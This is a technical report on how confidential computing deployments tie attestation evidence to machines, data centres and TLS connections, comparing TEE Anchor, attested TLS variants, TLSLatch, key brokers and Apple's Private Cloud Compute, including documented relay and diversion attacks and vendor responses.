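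The provider could have certified each attestation key instead of the chip number, but it would have to issue a new certificate after every security update, which changes the key but not the number. The provider can also revoke a certificate itself when it sells a server or suspects tampering, without waiting for Intel or AMD to investigate.

Sakurai built a command-line tool for SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA and ran each measurement at least 200 times. The extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds (36%) to ordinary verification for TDX and 5.5 milliseconds (4.5%) for SGX. The SGX percentage was lower because its ordinary check already involved a call to a remote service. Registering a server took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. The CCA figures use data from an emulator because no production hardware was available.

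These results measure only timing, and the delay would make no practical difference to an invoice payment. Sakurai didn't test the tool against a forged quote, so the case for its security depends on the argument about matching numbers. That argument seems sound if the attacker has no access to the provider's servers.

The harder assumption is that nobody with bad intentions can physically reach the provider's servers. Sakurai excludes attackers inside the premises and hardware compromised before delivery. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible sources of physical access. A technician who fitted an interposer to a registered server would extract a key with the right chip number. The bank therefore still has to trust the provider's locks, staff checks and purchasing. Without a TEE, it would also have to trust every administrator with remote access,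 since any of them could read the agent's memory.

The bank also has to trust the provider's records. If the provider sells a server and forgets to revoke its certificate, the bank will still accept the machine after the sale. The certificate identifies whoever looks after the machine, not the customer who rents it. A stranger who runs P in the same data centre passes every check in TEE Anchor, so the bank still needs the company's own credential before it pays for the pump parts.

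### Other ways to tie a machine to its premises

Several older designs address the same problem, and Sakurai compares them with TEE Anchor from the position of a competitor.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | What the relying party must also accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a cloud provider registered with it | SEV-SNP | Only cloud providers seem able to use it |
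| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | The owner's word about its premises |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation with its own certification authority | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA | The organisation's word about its premises |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines on hosts with a physical or virtual TPM | The security of the TPM |
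| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Machines in its shared registry | The registry and its members |

A VLEK is an attestation key that AMD derives for a particular cloud provider, so a report signed with it already identifies that provider. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are most similar to TEE Anchor. The owner signs a certificate over a different Intel number for the machine, and the verifier looks for the same number in Intel's certificate. A bank that dealt only with Intel servers would gain little by using TEE Anchor instead of these endorsements, and Intel already distributes the software for them. TEE Anchor is more useful to a bank whose customers use both Intel and AMD.

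*Proof of Cloud* proposed Data Center Execution Assurance in 2025. In its design, the TEE's report covers a key in a TPM on the host, and the cloud provider certifies the TPM. Sakurai objects that a TPM quote takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, but the bank could easily tolerate that delay for an €18,400 payment. A stronger objection is that a TPM brings its own flaws. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists a 2026 flaw that could let a local attacker with high privileges obtain a certificate for a falsified TPM key.

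The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a separate project that keeps a public registry of chips and their locations. Its members may inspect a machine in person or fit it with a tamper-evident radio tag, and they vote before adding an entry. This takes much more work than signing a certificate, but it gives the bank confirmation from parties other than the machine's operator, which TEE Anchor doesn't provide.

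The company could also put the check inside SPIRE. In 2023, Pontes and colleagues published a plugin that lets a SPIRE server attest a SEV-SNP virtual machine before issuing its identity. The bank then sees only an ordinary SPIFFE certificate and relies on the company's server to have checked the hardware evidence. If that server accepts every genuine AMD chip, a forged report from a machine outside the data centre could still result in a valid certificate, so the company would need to give the server a list of expected chips.

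## Identity and attestation in one TLS connection

The bank can't tell from checks on the chip and the data centre whether the machine that passed them is the one at the other end of its connection. The company's certificate and the attestation evidence can both be valid but belong to different computers.

Suppose the bank adds a safeguard for large payments. Before it releases the €18,400, it opens a TLS connection to the purchasing agent at agent.manufacturer.example and sends a one-time code. The bank releases the money once the code is returned, no matter who returns it. On this connection the bank is the TLS client and the agent is the server, as most research on the subject assumes. An intruder who has placed a false payment order needs to read the code. We assume the intruder can redirect the bank's traffic, for example by tampering with the company's network settings.

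### Evidence from another machine

P′ can answer the bank's call with evidence fetched from another machine that runs P. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposal for attesting client programs, calls this a relay attack.

In 2008 Bryan Parno described a version called the cuckoo attack, in which malware on a user's computer forwards the request to a TPM in a machine the attacker owns. The user believes the answer came from their own computer.

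In 2006, Goldman, Perez and Sailer proposed linking attestation to the endpoints of an encrypted tunnel. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, class this scheme with those that tie attestation evidence to the long-lived key that the server also uses to prove its identity. A thief who copies that key can pass both the identity and attestation checks from an ordinary computer by presenting evidence fetched from the genuine machine.

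### How TLS 1.3 makes its keys

The later attacks depend on which key the evidence covers, so the handshake needs a closer look. When the bank calls the agent:

1. The bank picks a secret number x and sends X = g^x with a random nonce, in a message called ClientHello. Here g is a public value, and the arithmetic makes it impractical to work out x from X.
2. The agent picks a secret y and sends Y = g^y with its own nonce, in ServerHello. Both ends can now compute g^xy, but an eavesdropper who has only X and Y cannot.
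3. The agent sends its certificate. In a message called CertificateVerify, it signs a record of the handshake so far with the certificate's private key.
4. Each end sends a Finished message, a checksum over the handshake made with a key derived from g^xy.

Sardar (2026) separates two of the keys that the bank derives along the way. In simplified form, with F as the derivation function, they are:

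handshake key = F(g^xy, messages up to ServerHello)

application key = F(g^xy, messages up to the agent's Finished)

The bank uses the handshake key only for its own Finished message. It encrypts the one-time code with the application key, so the intruder needs that key.

Both ends pick new values of x and y for every connection, whereas the certificate's key may last for months. Someone who steals that key can impersonate the agent on new connections but cannot decrypt its earlier ones.

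### Before, during or after the handshake

An attested TLS connection also carries attestation evidence about one or both ends. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) sorts attested TLS designs by when the machine signs this evidence.

Intel's RA-TLS produces the attestation evidence before the handshake. A program inside the TEE generates a key pair, called EK here, and requests evidence with a hash of the public key in the report data. It then puts the evidence in a self-signed certificate. The handshake runs as usual, and the program uses EK to sign CertificateVerify. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), Intel's paper on the design, says that putting the evidence in the certificate kept changes to the TLS library small. It also warns that a compromised machine could pass off another machine's properties as its own if nothing tied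 the evidence to the channel.

Evidence signed in advance may be old. Yaroslav Rosomakho, who co-chairs the IETF's SEAT group, has argued in a personal capacity that a short validity period and a trustworthy clock are enough for some uses. Sardar replies that clocks in confidential computing are not trustworthy, so the client cannot be sure of the machine's state at the time it connects.

For attestation during the handshake, the bank adds a nonce to ClientHello. The agent's machine signs evidence that contains the nonce and usually a hash of EK's public key, then sends the evidence with the handshake messages. The bank can check the evidence before it sends any data.

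The third approach completes an ordinary handshake first. It can then use exported authenticators, a TLS feature that lets either end prove something more about itself over an existing connection. In the exchange Usama and Tiru (2026) describe, the client sends an authenticator request, and the server replies with the evidence in another set of Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished messages.

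Both ends can also derive a value, called an exporter value, from the secrets of their connection. If the agent's software includes this value in the evidence, the bank can compare it with its own. An intruder in the middle has separate connections to the agent and the bank, with different exporter values, so the value in evidence made for the agent's connection doesn't match the bank's.

| When the machine signs | Message that carries the evidence | What the evidence contains | Main weakness |
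|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | The server's certificate | A hash of EK's public key | The evidence may be old |
| During the handshake | A handshake message | The client's nonce, usually with a hash of EK's public key | It doesn't cover later changes to the machine |
| After the handshake | An authenticator sent over the finished connection | A value derived from the connection's secrets | The application might send data before the check ends |

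### Evidence in place of a certificate

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses RA-TLS and TLS-a, an IETF proposal that adds a nonce for freshness. Both send evidence instead of an ordinary certificate. The bank therefore learns that a genuine chip is running P and that P holds EK, but nothing in the handshake links EK to agent.manufacturer.example.

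The intruder can rent a machine, load P and direct the bank's call there. The evidence is correct and EK signs the handshake, so the bank sends the code. This copy of P is unmodified, but it uses settings and order records that the intruder supplied, so it confirms the false order. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura call this a diversion attack, and it works even if every part of the attestation is perfect.

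In a second version, an intruder with an attestation key stolen from any machine forges evidence for their own EK and answers the bank with P′. Both versions would fail in ordinary TLS, because the intruder couldn't sign with the private key for the company's certificate.

In a message to the IETF's TLS group, Sardar traced both failures to one decision, which was to replace authentication with attestation instead of adding attestation to it. The remedy uses two signed statements:

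- The certificate authority signs (ID, pubLTK), where ID is the agent's name and pubLTK is the public half of its long-term key.
- The attestation key signs (m, pubEK), where m is the measurement of the software and pubEK is the public half of EK.

The agent must then prove on the same connection that it holds both private keys. A stranger who runs P has a suitable EK but not the company's long-term key. An intruder who copies the long-term key onto an ordinary computer has no evidence for any EK they hold. An intruder with a stolen attestation key can forge the evidence but still has to get the long-term key from the company's own machine.

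Sardar also listed obstacles to building this. CertificateVerify can prove possession of only one key, and nobody had settled who should issue a long-term identity to a confidential virtual machine. The company also needs a safe way to get the long-term key onto that machine.

The team found the attacks with ProVerif, a tool that searches a simplified model of a protocol for sequences of messages that break a stated property. Their model treated the client and the verifier as one party, and Sardar warned that it would therefore miss some attacks.

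### Relay attacks with a leaked key

A further attack becomes possible if EK's private half leaks. Gu and colleagues describe it for protocols in which the evidence covers the same key that signs the handshake:

1. The intruder intercepts the bank's ClientHello, which contains X and the nonce n.
2. They pick their own secret y′ and answer with g^y′.
3. They pass n to the genuine agent over a separate connection and receive fresh evidence that contains n, P's measurements and EK's public key.
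4. They forward this evidence to the bank and sign the handshake with the leaked key.
5. The bank and the intruder both compute g^xy′, and the bank sends the one-time code under a key that the intruder knows.

The intruder can also relay messages between the bank and the genuine agent, so that everything appears to work normally. The bank can't tell that somebody else chose y′, because nothing in the evidence depends on it, even though the nonce is fresh and the evidence covers the right key.

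Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for running AI, had this weakness. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, it affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, because Cocos AI tied the attestation evidence to the ephemeral key but not to the TLS channel.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet studied the problem more generally in a paper for ESORICS 2026, a security conference. They began with a model that already included a fix for diversion, in order to see what remained. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, summarise the results. The analysis covers seven choices of what to put in the evidence during the handshake:

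| No. | Value in the evidence | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | No current product listed |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | No current product listed |
| 3 | An early exporter value | No current product listed |
| 4 | The server's public key | No current product listed |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter value | No current product listed |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification for its AI |
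| 7 | Attestation nonce, early exporter value and server's public key | An older version of an IETF draft |

None of these values depends on g^xy. The intruder can copy the nonces from ClientHello, and anyone can get the public key. TLS derives an early exporter value before the server has contributed anything, so its secret input is a constant unless the two ends already share a key.

They tested each choice against three goals, which they call correlation goals:

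- G1: the evidence belongs to the same g^xy as the client's connection.
- G2: it belongs to the client's handshake key.
- G3: it belongs to the client's application key.

G3 implies G2, and G2 implies G1, because each key depends on g^xy and the application key covers a longer record of the same handshake. The bank needs G3 because the application key protects the code. ProVerif found all seven choices insecure. The team proposes a repair but says attestation during the handshake may never achieve G3 on its own.

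### How likely is the leak?

EK's private half normally stays in the confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists physical access and advanced side-channel or transient execution attacks as ways to extract it. A side-channel attack infers a secret from signs such as timing, and a transient execution attack recovers traces of work the processor started and then discarded. These attacks are difficult, but the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine.

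The key could also be weak from the start. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point to a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors supply numbers that aren't random enough while reporting success. They don't claim that any attested TLS product made a weak key this way.

At the SEAT group's March 2026 meeting, Ionuț Mihalcea of Arm asked why the analysis considers only a leak of EK, when the other key might leak instead. Sardar replied that the team doesn't deny other leaks, but the EK leak is the one that leads to the attack. Markus Rudy, who works on Contrast, added that a leaked private key doesn't necessarily mean all security is lost, and gave the exchange of X and Y in TLS as an example.

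Rudy's point seems right. The agent may use EK for many connections but uses y for only one, so a protocol that fails when EK leaks loses protection that ordinary TLS provides against a stolen certificate key. But an intruder who can read EK from the agent's memory can perhaps read the one-time code there too, which no binding would prevent. The stronger binding matters most when the intruder obtained EK some time ago and no longer has access to the machine.

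### How the vendors responded

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet first reported the problem to a vendor on 7 October 2025. Cocos AI published an advisory on 23 March 2026, and the CVE followed three days later with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

More responses came over the summer. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its sample implementation on 22 July, and the related IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. On 29 July, Edgeless Systems acknowledged that Contrast was vulnerable to relay attacks. Privasys, which makes attested TLS libraries, published several advisories on 3 September. The next day it archived the affected designs in two libraries and switched those libraries to attestation after the handshake. In September, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's AI vulnerable. Their timeline includes no acknowledgement from Meta.

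The "considered harmful" draft gives the view of its ten authors, and the SEAT group has not endorsed it. Its 14 published entries make the case look broader than it is, because three are different databases' records of the same Cocos AI flaw and seven concern Privasys. Two of the most severe entries describe Contrast failing to detect some substituted software images and Cocos AI accepting evidence with empty report data. A product that attests after the handshake could have either bug.

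The draft also compares the score of 7.5 with lower scores for hardware attacks such as Fabricked, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But the comparison leaves out one of the most serious hardware attacks, TEE.fail, which has no score in the draft's table and which the chip makers treat as out of scope. The relay attack is still well supported, since several vendors have confirmed it in their own products.

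### The dispute in the SEAT group

The SEAT group's IETF charter limits its work to TLS 1.3 and later. The charter allows new TLS extensions and the use of exporter values, but forbids new or altered TLS messages and any change to how TLS derives its keys.

Yaron Sheffer presented the exported-authenticator design at the November 2025 meeting and asked whether the group wanted to adopt it. According to the meeting minutes, IETF's *SEAT* (2025), Giri Mandyam thought attestation during the handshake could be combined with attestation after it. Area director Paul Wouters told the group to pick the best solution and said that nothing was excluded yet.

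Sheffer and others also proposed attestation during the handshake. In January, Rescorla (2026) objected in *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter* that their draft "plainly violates" the group's charter because it added a message and extended the key derivation. Rescorla wrote the TLS 1.3 specification, so his reading has some weight, but he took no position on whether the design was secure. Sheffer revised the draft and asked the group to adopt it in March. He believed the revised draft was within the charter, but Sardar disagreed.

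Both men have a stake in more than one proposal. Sheffer has presented both designs, and Sardar, a supporter of the exported-authenticator draft, presented its formal analysis. They also worked together on a 2025 paper whose design ties evidence to the secret g^xy by changing the TLS software.

#### The case for attesting during the handshake

The best argument for checking the evidence during the handshake is that the bank can't send the code too early. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) explains that the connection can't be used until the bank has accepted the evidence, and a rejection ends the handshake with an error. If the check comes afterwards, a failed check can limit further damage but can't recover data that an application has already sent. Wouters raised the same concern in November, asking how to stop an application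 from using the connection before attestation has succeeded.

Attestation during the handshake may also save a trip across the network, but how much this helps depends on the distance and the hardware. In a quick test with Contrast, Rudy measured a median of 140 milliseconds to set up a connection and deliver evidence from SEV-SNP, and 1,020 milliseconds from TDX. Checking the TDX evidence took another 340 milliseconds. Opening a basic network connection to a neighbouring machine took under 2 milliseconds, so an extra trip there would hardly matter. Rosomakho noted that it could matter more between continents.

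Ritz and colleagues consider it natural to combine attestation during the handshake with attestation after it for long connections that need protection from the first message. They also think one protocol for both stages would suit small devices, which could then use the same code for joining a network and for later checks.

#### The case for attesting afterwards

Sardar argues that long connections need attestation after the handshake anyway, because evidence collected at the start goes out of date. The bank could do the first check immediately after the handshake and hold back its data until the check succeeds. Attestation during the handshake would then add complexity without covering any extra case.

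Leaving the TLS handshake unchanged also makes the design easier to maintain. Rudy's team put verification inside the handshake for Contrast and hit timeouts, because verification usually calls remote services. TLS error messages also had too little detail to explain a failed check. He thinks a protocol that runs on top of TLS might be much easier to formally verify, since existing proofs about TLS would still hold.

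The exported-authenticator design also has gaps. In February 2025 Sardar thought an early version was open to both diversion attacks, though he had not yet analysed it formally. In March 2026 Jonathan Hoyland, who analysed exported authenticators, warned that two of them on the same connection may come from different devices. So if the bank asks for new evidence an hour later, it needs another way to confirm that the same machine answered.

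Software support is also limited. Usama and Peg (2026) knew of only one open-source reference implementation of exported authenticators, and it was incomplete. They had to write some message types from scratch because those in Rustls, a widely used TLS library, are private by design. They expect the approach to work well between servers and through proxies, but to take longer to reach browsers.

#### Does the binding need a secret?

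The two camps also disagree about what the evidence must contain. Ritz and colleagues accept either a secret, such as an exporter value, or something public, such as a record of the handshake. They reason that the record never repeats in another connection because it includes fresh values from both ends. They require separate values for the client and the server, so that neither can reuse the other's evidence. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues argue that only a shared secret prevents relay attacks, and they consider the revised handshake proposal vulnerable because it doesn't use one.

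A value that never repeats stops the intruder from replaying evidence made for another connection. But if a genuine machine will sign any value it receives, the intruder can ask it to sign the value from their own connection with the bank. A secret value doesn't prevent this either, because the intruder has the secrets of their own connection. With either kind of value, the attested software must therefore put only its own connection's value into the evidence.

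#### Where the group stands

The group has moved slowly. According to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March, six people thought the use-case draft was ready for adoption, nobody was opposed and 13 had no opinion. Only seven people had read the latest draft on attestation during the handshake, and 19 had not. The chairs wanted to adopt the use cases first and then compare the protocols against them.

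In July, Ritz and colleagues offered their architecture, an individual draft, as input to that work. In September, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still cited the handshake proposal as an individual draft, so the group had apparently not adopted it by then. A finished standard does not seem close, and companies that need attested TLS before then have to choose a design themselves.

### TLSLatch

In September 2026 Gu and colleagues published TLSLatch, which ties attestation evidence to a single connection without changing the application, its certificate or the TLS library. It works much like Rosomakho's earlier proposal for a separate gate that blocks application data until attestation succeeds.

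They first set out what an intruder needs to read the bank's code while passing every check. Let T be the ability to pass the identity check, R access to a protected machine that the bank's policy accepts, and B a copy of the secret behind the evidence. Either of two combinations is enough:

T and R → attack succeeds

T and B → attack succeeds

The first applies only if the intruder can also read what the protected machine receives. If one key serves both as the server's identity and as the key in the evidence, anyone who steals it gets both T and B. TLSLatch avoids this by tying the evidence to Y, the value the agent creates for one connection. The secret behind the evidence is then y, and stealing the certificate's key doesn't reveal it.

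For the bank's call to the agent, it works as follows:

1. The bank's ClientHello leaves as usual. A gate on the bank's computer holds back everything that the bank tries to send after it.
2. The agent answers with a ServerHello that contains Y. An observer program in the confidential virtual machine sees this message and checks that a live connection on the same machine sent it.
3. The observer requests evidence with b = H(server role, group, Y) in the report data, where the group specifies the kind of arithmetic in use.
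4. The bank's gate computes b from the Y that it received, compares the two and checks the measurements. The TLS library checks the company's certificate in the normal way.
5. If the evidence passes, the gate releases the waiting messages and stops handling the connection. Otherwise it drops them.

An intruder with the company's certificate key can still answer with g^y′. But the observer attests only values it observed its own machine send, so the intruder has no evidence for g^y′. If the intruder forwards the agent's Y instead, the evidence passes verification, but the intruder can't compute g^xy and so can't read the bank's code.

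Y is public, so the design shows how public binding can work when the attested software checks where the value came from. Gu and colleagues prove that an intruder who has only the certificate key can recover a random secret of ℓ bits with probability at most 2^−ℓ plus a negligible amount. The proof assumes that the observer, the operating system and the TLS library behave correctly and keep y inside the protected machine. It also assumes that nobody can forge evidence, so its guarantee would not hold if an attestation key were stolen.

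The guarantee covers only full handshakes, so the bank has to turn off the TLS features that resume an earlier connection or send data in the first message. One successful check lasts for the whole connection, so TLSLatch doesn't detect changes to the agent while the connection is open.

#### Measured costs

Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a server with Hygon CSV, a Chinese TEE for virtual machines, and with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. They report the following averages for the time to connect and send one request:

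| Client | 1 KB request with TLSLatch | Extra time for 64 MB, compared with plain TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 6.09 ms | 4.6% |
| Windows | 13.04 ms | 1.7% |
| macOS | 10.53 ms | 0.4% |

For the small request, TLSLatch added between 2.89 and 5.84 milliseconds to plain TLS. The overhead is proportionally lower for large transfers because the gate does no further work after the check. On Linux, TLSLatch took almost exactly as long as the 2025 design that changes the TLS software, which needed 6.10 milliseconds. The added time stayed near 4 milliseconds as the network delay rose to 100 milliseconds, because attestation runs during the handshake.

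Alibaba's confidential AI service, which encrypts each request separately, was faster than TLSLatch for small requests once it had set up a key. For 64 MB requests, TLSLatch took 44% to 82% less time.

The developers took these measurements themselves and had to adapt the rival systems to Hygon's hardware. They measured speed and resource use but report no test against an actual relay attack. The Hygon chip produced an attestation report in about 3.4 milliseconds, so the same design would be far slower on Intel servers if TDX evidence takes anywhere near the one second that Rudy measured.

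The overhead is much higher on a busy server, because each new connection needs its own report. With 64 concurrent requests, TLSLatch handled about 271 requests per second, while plain TLS handled roughly 3,075. That would probably be enough for calls about large payments, but not for a popular AI service where every user opens a new connection.

Gu and colleagues offer a batch mode for such services, in which one report covers many connections. It reached 94% of the speed of plain TLS. However, connections no longer wait for confirmation, which arrived 4.4 to 4.7 seconds after the oldest connection in a batch. The bank would have sent the one-time code by then, and the intruder would have had several seconds to use it.

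## Keys released only to approved software

Attested TLS requires the bank to check evidence whenever it connects to the agent. With key release, the company could instead check the agent's machine and hand over the agent's signing key only if the machine passes. The bank would then receive an ordinary certificate and signature. If only approved software can get the key, a valid signature also implies that approved software made the signature.

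### How a key broker works

A key broker is a service that stores secret keys and has a release policy for each one. Suppose the company's broker stores sk, the private key for the purchasing agent's certificate. P starts in a confidential virtual machine without sk and gets it as follows:

1. P contacts the broker, which replies with an unpredictable nonce n.
2. P generates a fresh key pair inside the virtual machine. It requests evidence with H(n || e) in the report data, where e is the new public key, and sends the evidence and e to the broker.
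3. The broker checks the evidence's signature and certificate chain. It then computes H(n || e) itself and compares the result with the report data.
4. The broker compares the measurements with the reference values in the release policy for sk.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts sk with e and sends it. P decrypts it with the fresh private key, which has never left the machine's protected memory.

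The fresh key stops P′ from obtaining sk with another machine's evidence. If P′ forwards n to a machine that runs P, the evidence passes, but the broker encrypts sk for that machine and P′ can't read it. If P′ replaces that machine's public key with its own key e′, H(n || e′) doesn't match the report data.

The other machine can still read sk, though, and it might belong to the intruder, who could give P false order records as in a diversion attack. The release policy therefore also has to cover whose machine it is, for example by listing the chips that the company rents. With such a policy, the bank can reason as follows:

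1. The signature is valid, so the sender can use sk.
2. Only machines that passed the broker's check received sk.
3. Those machines belonged to the company and were running P.
4. P doesn't reveal sk or sign requests for other programs, so P sent this request.

The bank sees neither the policy nor the evidence, so it has to take the company's word for steps 2 and 3. Step 4 fails if P has a serious bug.

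A broker can release other secrets too. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a broker for Kubernetes that lets a company license an expensive model without letting the customer copy it. The company gives the customer the weights on an encrypted disk and gives the broker the key. The broker releases the key only to a container that runs the approved image with the approved start-up arguments. The broker runs in its own confidential virtual machine.

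The developers found that their evidence covered the whole machine at launch, before Kubernetes started any containers. Two different containers on one machine therefore had the same evidence, and a broker relying on it would have given either container the other's secrets. If the company had run P next to a tool for scanning invoices, the tool could have got sk. Confidential AI had to give each workload its own identity, and it couldn't rely on Kubernetes' central control software for this because it treats that software as hostile.

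### Where the key comes from

Microsoft's *ADR 0010* (2026) proposes key release for AgentMesh, a project that gives AI agents names and signing keys. It is a design proposal for a first version on Azure, where a key vault would release an agent's key once Azure's attestation service had checked a SEV-SNP report. A relying party could also see where the key came from:

| Origin | Where the key starts | If the machine restarts | What the bank learns |
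|---|---|---|---|
| Local | In ordinary software | The agent reuses the stored key | Nothing about the machine |
| Released | In the vault | The vault checks the machine and releases the same key | The machine passed the vault's policy |
| Generated in the TEE | In the machine's protected memory | The agent probably needs a new key and has to register it | The key belongs to this attested machine |

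A released key is convenient for the purchasing agent because the company can move P to a new machine without telling the bank. A generated key is better protected from anyone who can get into the vault, and Microsoft rates it the strongest of the three at keeping the key in one place.

The proposal also requires an agent to stop if its policy mandates a TEE and attestation fails. An agent that silently fell back to a local key would keep paying invoices, and the bank might never notice that the agent was no longer using a TEE-protected key.

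### An update, a rollback and a revocation

Suppose P is version 4 of the vendor's software, with measurement m₄, and the vendor releases version 5, with measurement m₅. The release policy for sk contains only m₄. As with an image digest in SPIRE, staff have to review version 5 and change the policy to {m₄, m₅} before they install the new version. They can then replace the machines one at a time and finally reduce the policy to {m₅}.

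The bank sees the same name, certificate and public key throughout. If it checked measurements itself, it would need new reference values for every release. *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in the messaging app Signal, whose users look up contacts through a service in a TEE. The app contains the rules for checking that service, so changing the service's code means updating the app on more than 40 million users' devices.

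Suppose somebody discovers that a specially written invoice can make version 4 run an intruder's code. An intruder who can deploy software at the company starts version 4 again and sends it such an invoice. The evidence is genuine and the staff once approved this exact software, so the broker releases sk if m₄ is still in the policy. It also releases sk if the staff removed m₄ but the intruder restores an old backup of the policy, so the policy needs its own protection against rollback. In its proposal, Microsoft tells operators to maintain their reference values but sets no rule for retiring old ones.

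Removing m₄ also does nothing about machines that already have sk in memory. To stop those, the company has to revoke the certificate or let it expire:

| Company's action | Version 4, started later | Version 4, already running | Thief with a copy of sk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes m₄ from the policy | Gets no key | Keeps signing | Keeps signing |
| Revokes the certificate for sk | Gets a key that the bank rejects | The bank rejects it | The bank rejects it |
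| Does both and gives version 5 a new key | Gets no key | The bank rejects it | The bank rejects it |

Revoking only the certificate would also stop version 5, which uses the same key. All of this depends on the bank checking for revoked certificates. If it doesn't, the company can issue certificates that last an hour and attest the machine again before each renewal.

### When a released key leaks

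An intruder who copies sk out of a machine can run P′ on a laptop and sign payments as the company. The intruder doesn't need to contact the broker, so the broker's checks can't prevent this. The bank will still conclude that P sent the request.

A forged quote has the same lasting effect, because someone with a stolen attestation key, such as the one in the TEE.fail attack, needs to deceive the broker only once. They still have sk after Intel revokes the attestation key. The company then has to replace every key the broker might have released to a forger.

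Giving each machine its own key limits the damage from a leak. The company can revoke one certificate without stopping its other machines, and can use its logs to find which machine's key signed a bad payment. If all the machines share sk, one leak exposes them all, as happened with the master key of the Secret blockchain network.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices that need a larger model than the device can run. The phone does the broker's job in this system, and the secret it protects is the user's own request. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the design it published in 2024, a request goes as follows:

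1. The phone asks a load balancer for servers, which Apple calls nodes. The load balancer suggests a few that are probably free.
2. The phone validates each node's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the software releases in a public log.
3. The phone encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key to the public key of each node that passed.
4. A node decrypts the request with a private key that its Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor, protects from copying. It runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

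The load balancer can't read the request, because it has none of the nodes' private keys.

For the pump invoice, the bank needs to know whose copy of P is asking for money, whereas the phone only has to check that the node is a genuine part of PCC and runs a release from the log. The phone can use any node that passes, and Apple uses this flexibility to protect individual users. An outside company's relay hides the phone's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is authorised without identifying the sender. An attacker who has taken over one node therefore can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it. The node certificates still matter because they keep out machines that aren't in Apple's inventory.

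#### What the public log adds

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't change unnoticed. Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. With four releases whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the operator signs

R = H(H(h₁ || h₂) || H(h₃ || h₄))

To prove that h₃ is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁ || h₂), and anyone can recompute R. A proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. If the operator alters or deletes an old release, R changes, and people who kept the earlier value can detect the change.

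An operator could still show one signed list to most people and another to a chosen victim. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* describes the usual defence, in which independent parties called witnesses check that the log has only grown and countersign its current state. Clients accept only a countersigned state.

The log keeps Apple from quietly running special software for one user. The phone would refuse a node whose measurements were missing from the log, and if Apple logged the special release, researchers could find it. Apple could still approve harmful software, but the log would keep a lasting record of the approval.

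#### Published images and outside inspection

A measurement in a log is useful to researchers only if they can get the software that produced it. Apple promised to publish every production image within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. Phones can therefore send requests to a release for weeks before anyone outside Apple can examine it, so researchers might find a problem only after users have relied on the software.

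Researchers can use the tools from Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to check the log's consistency, download the files for each release and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. SecurityWeek reported that Apple also released the source code for some components, including the one that checks the nodes' attestations and the one that enforces the log check on users' devices.

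Researchers could check more if they had all the source code and if builds were reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Anyone could then compile the source, hash the result and compare it with the measurement in the log. Apple publishes only part of its security-critical source, so researchers have to study much of PCC as compiled code, which is slower and makes mistakes easier to miss.

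Inspection has found at least one serious flaw. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) reports that a faulty check during a server's start-up let Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, write files with the highest privileges and divert data connected with AI requests to his own machine. A release with this flaw would still match its entry in the log, so phones would accept it. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) announced in July that Selmanaj had received $150,000 for finding the flaw. The published software and large reward gave an outsider the means and a reason to look for it.

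#### What users must take from Apple

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, objected that the attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. On its own hardware, Apple makes the chip, certifies the node, approves the software, and writes the phone software that checks all three. A dishonest Apple could certify a key outside any real node and use it to sign false measurements, and the log would not show this.

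Apple's answer is partly procedural. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, and several teams check the servers again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple also commissioned an audit of how it brings nodes into service. In Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), Ernst & Young describes examining those controls for the year to 30 April 2026. These measures make a secret substitution harder to organise, but users can't verify them from a phone.

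#### PCC on Google's servers

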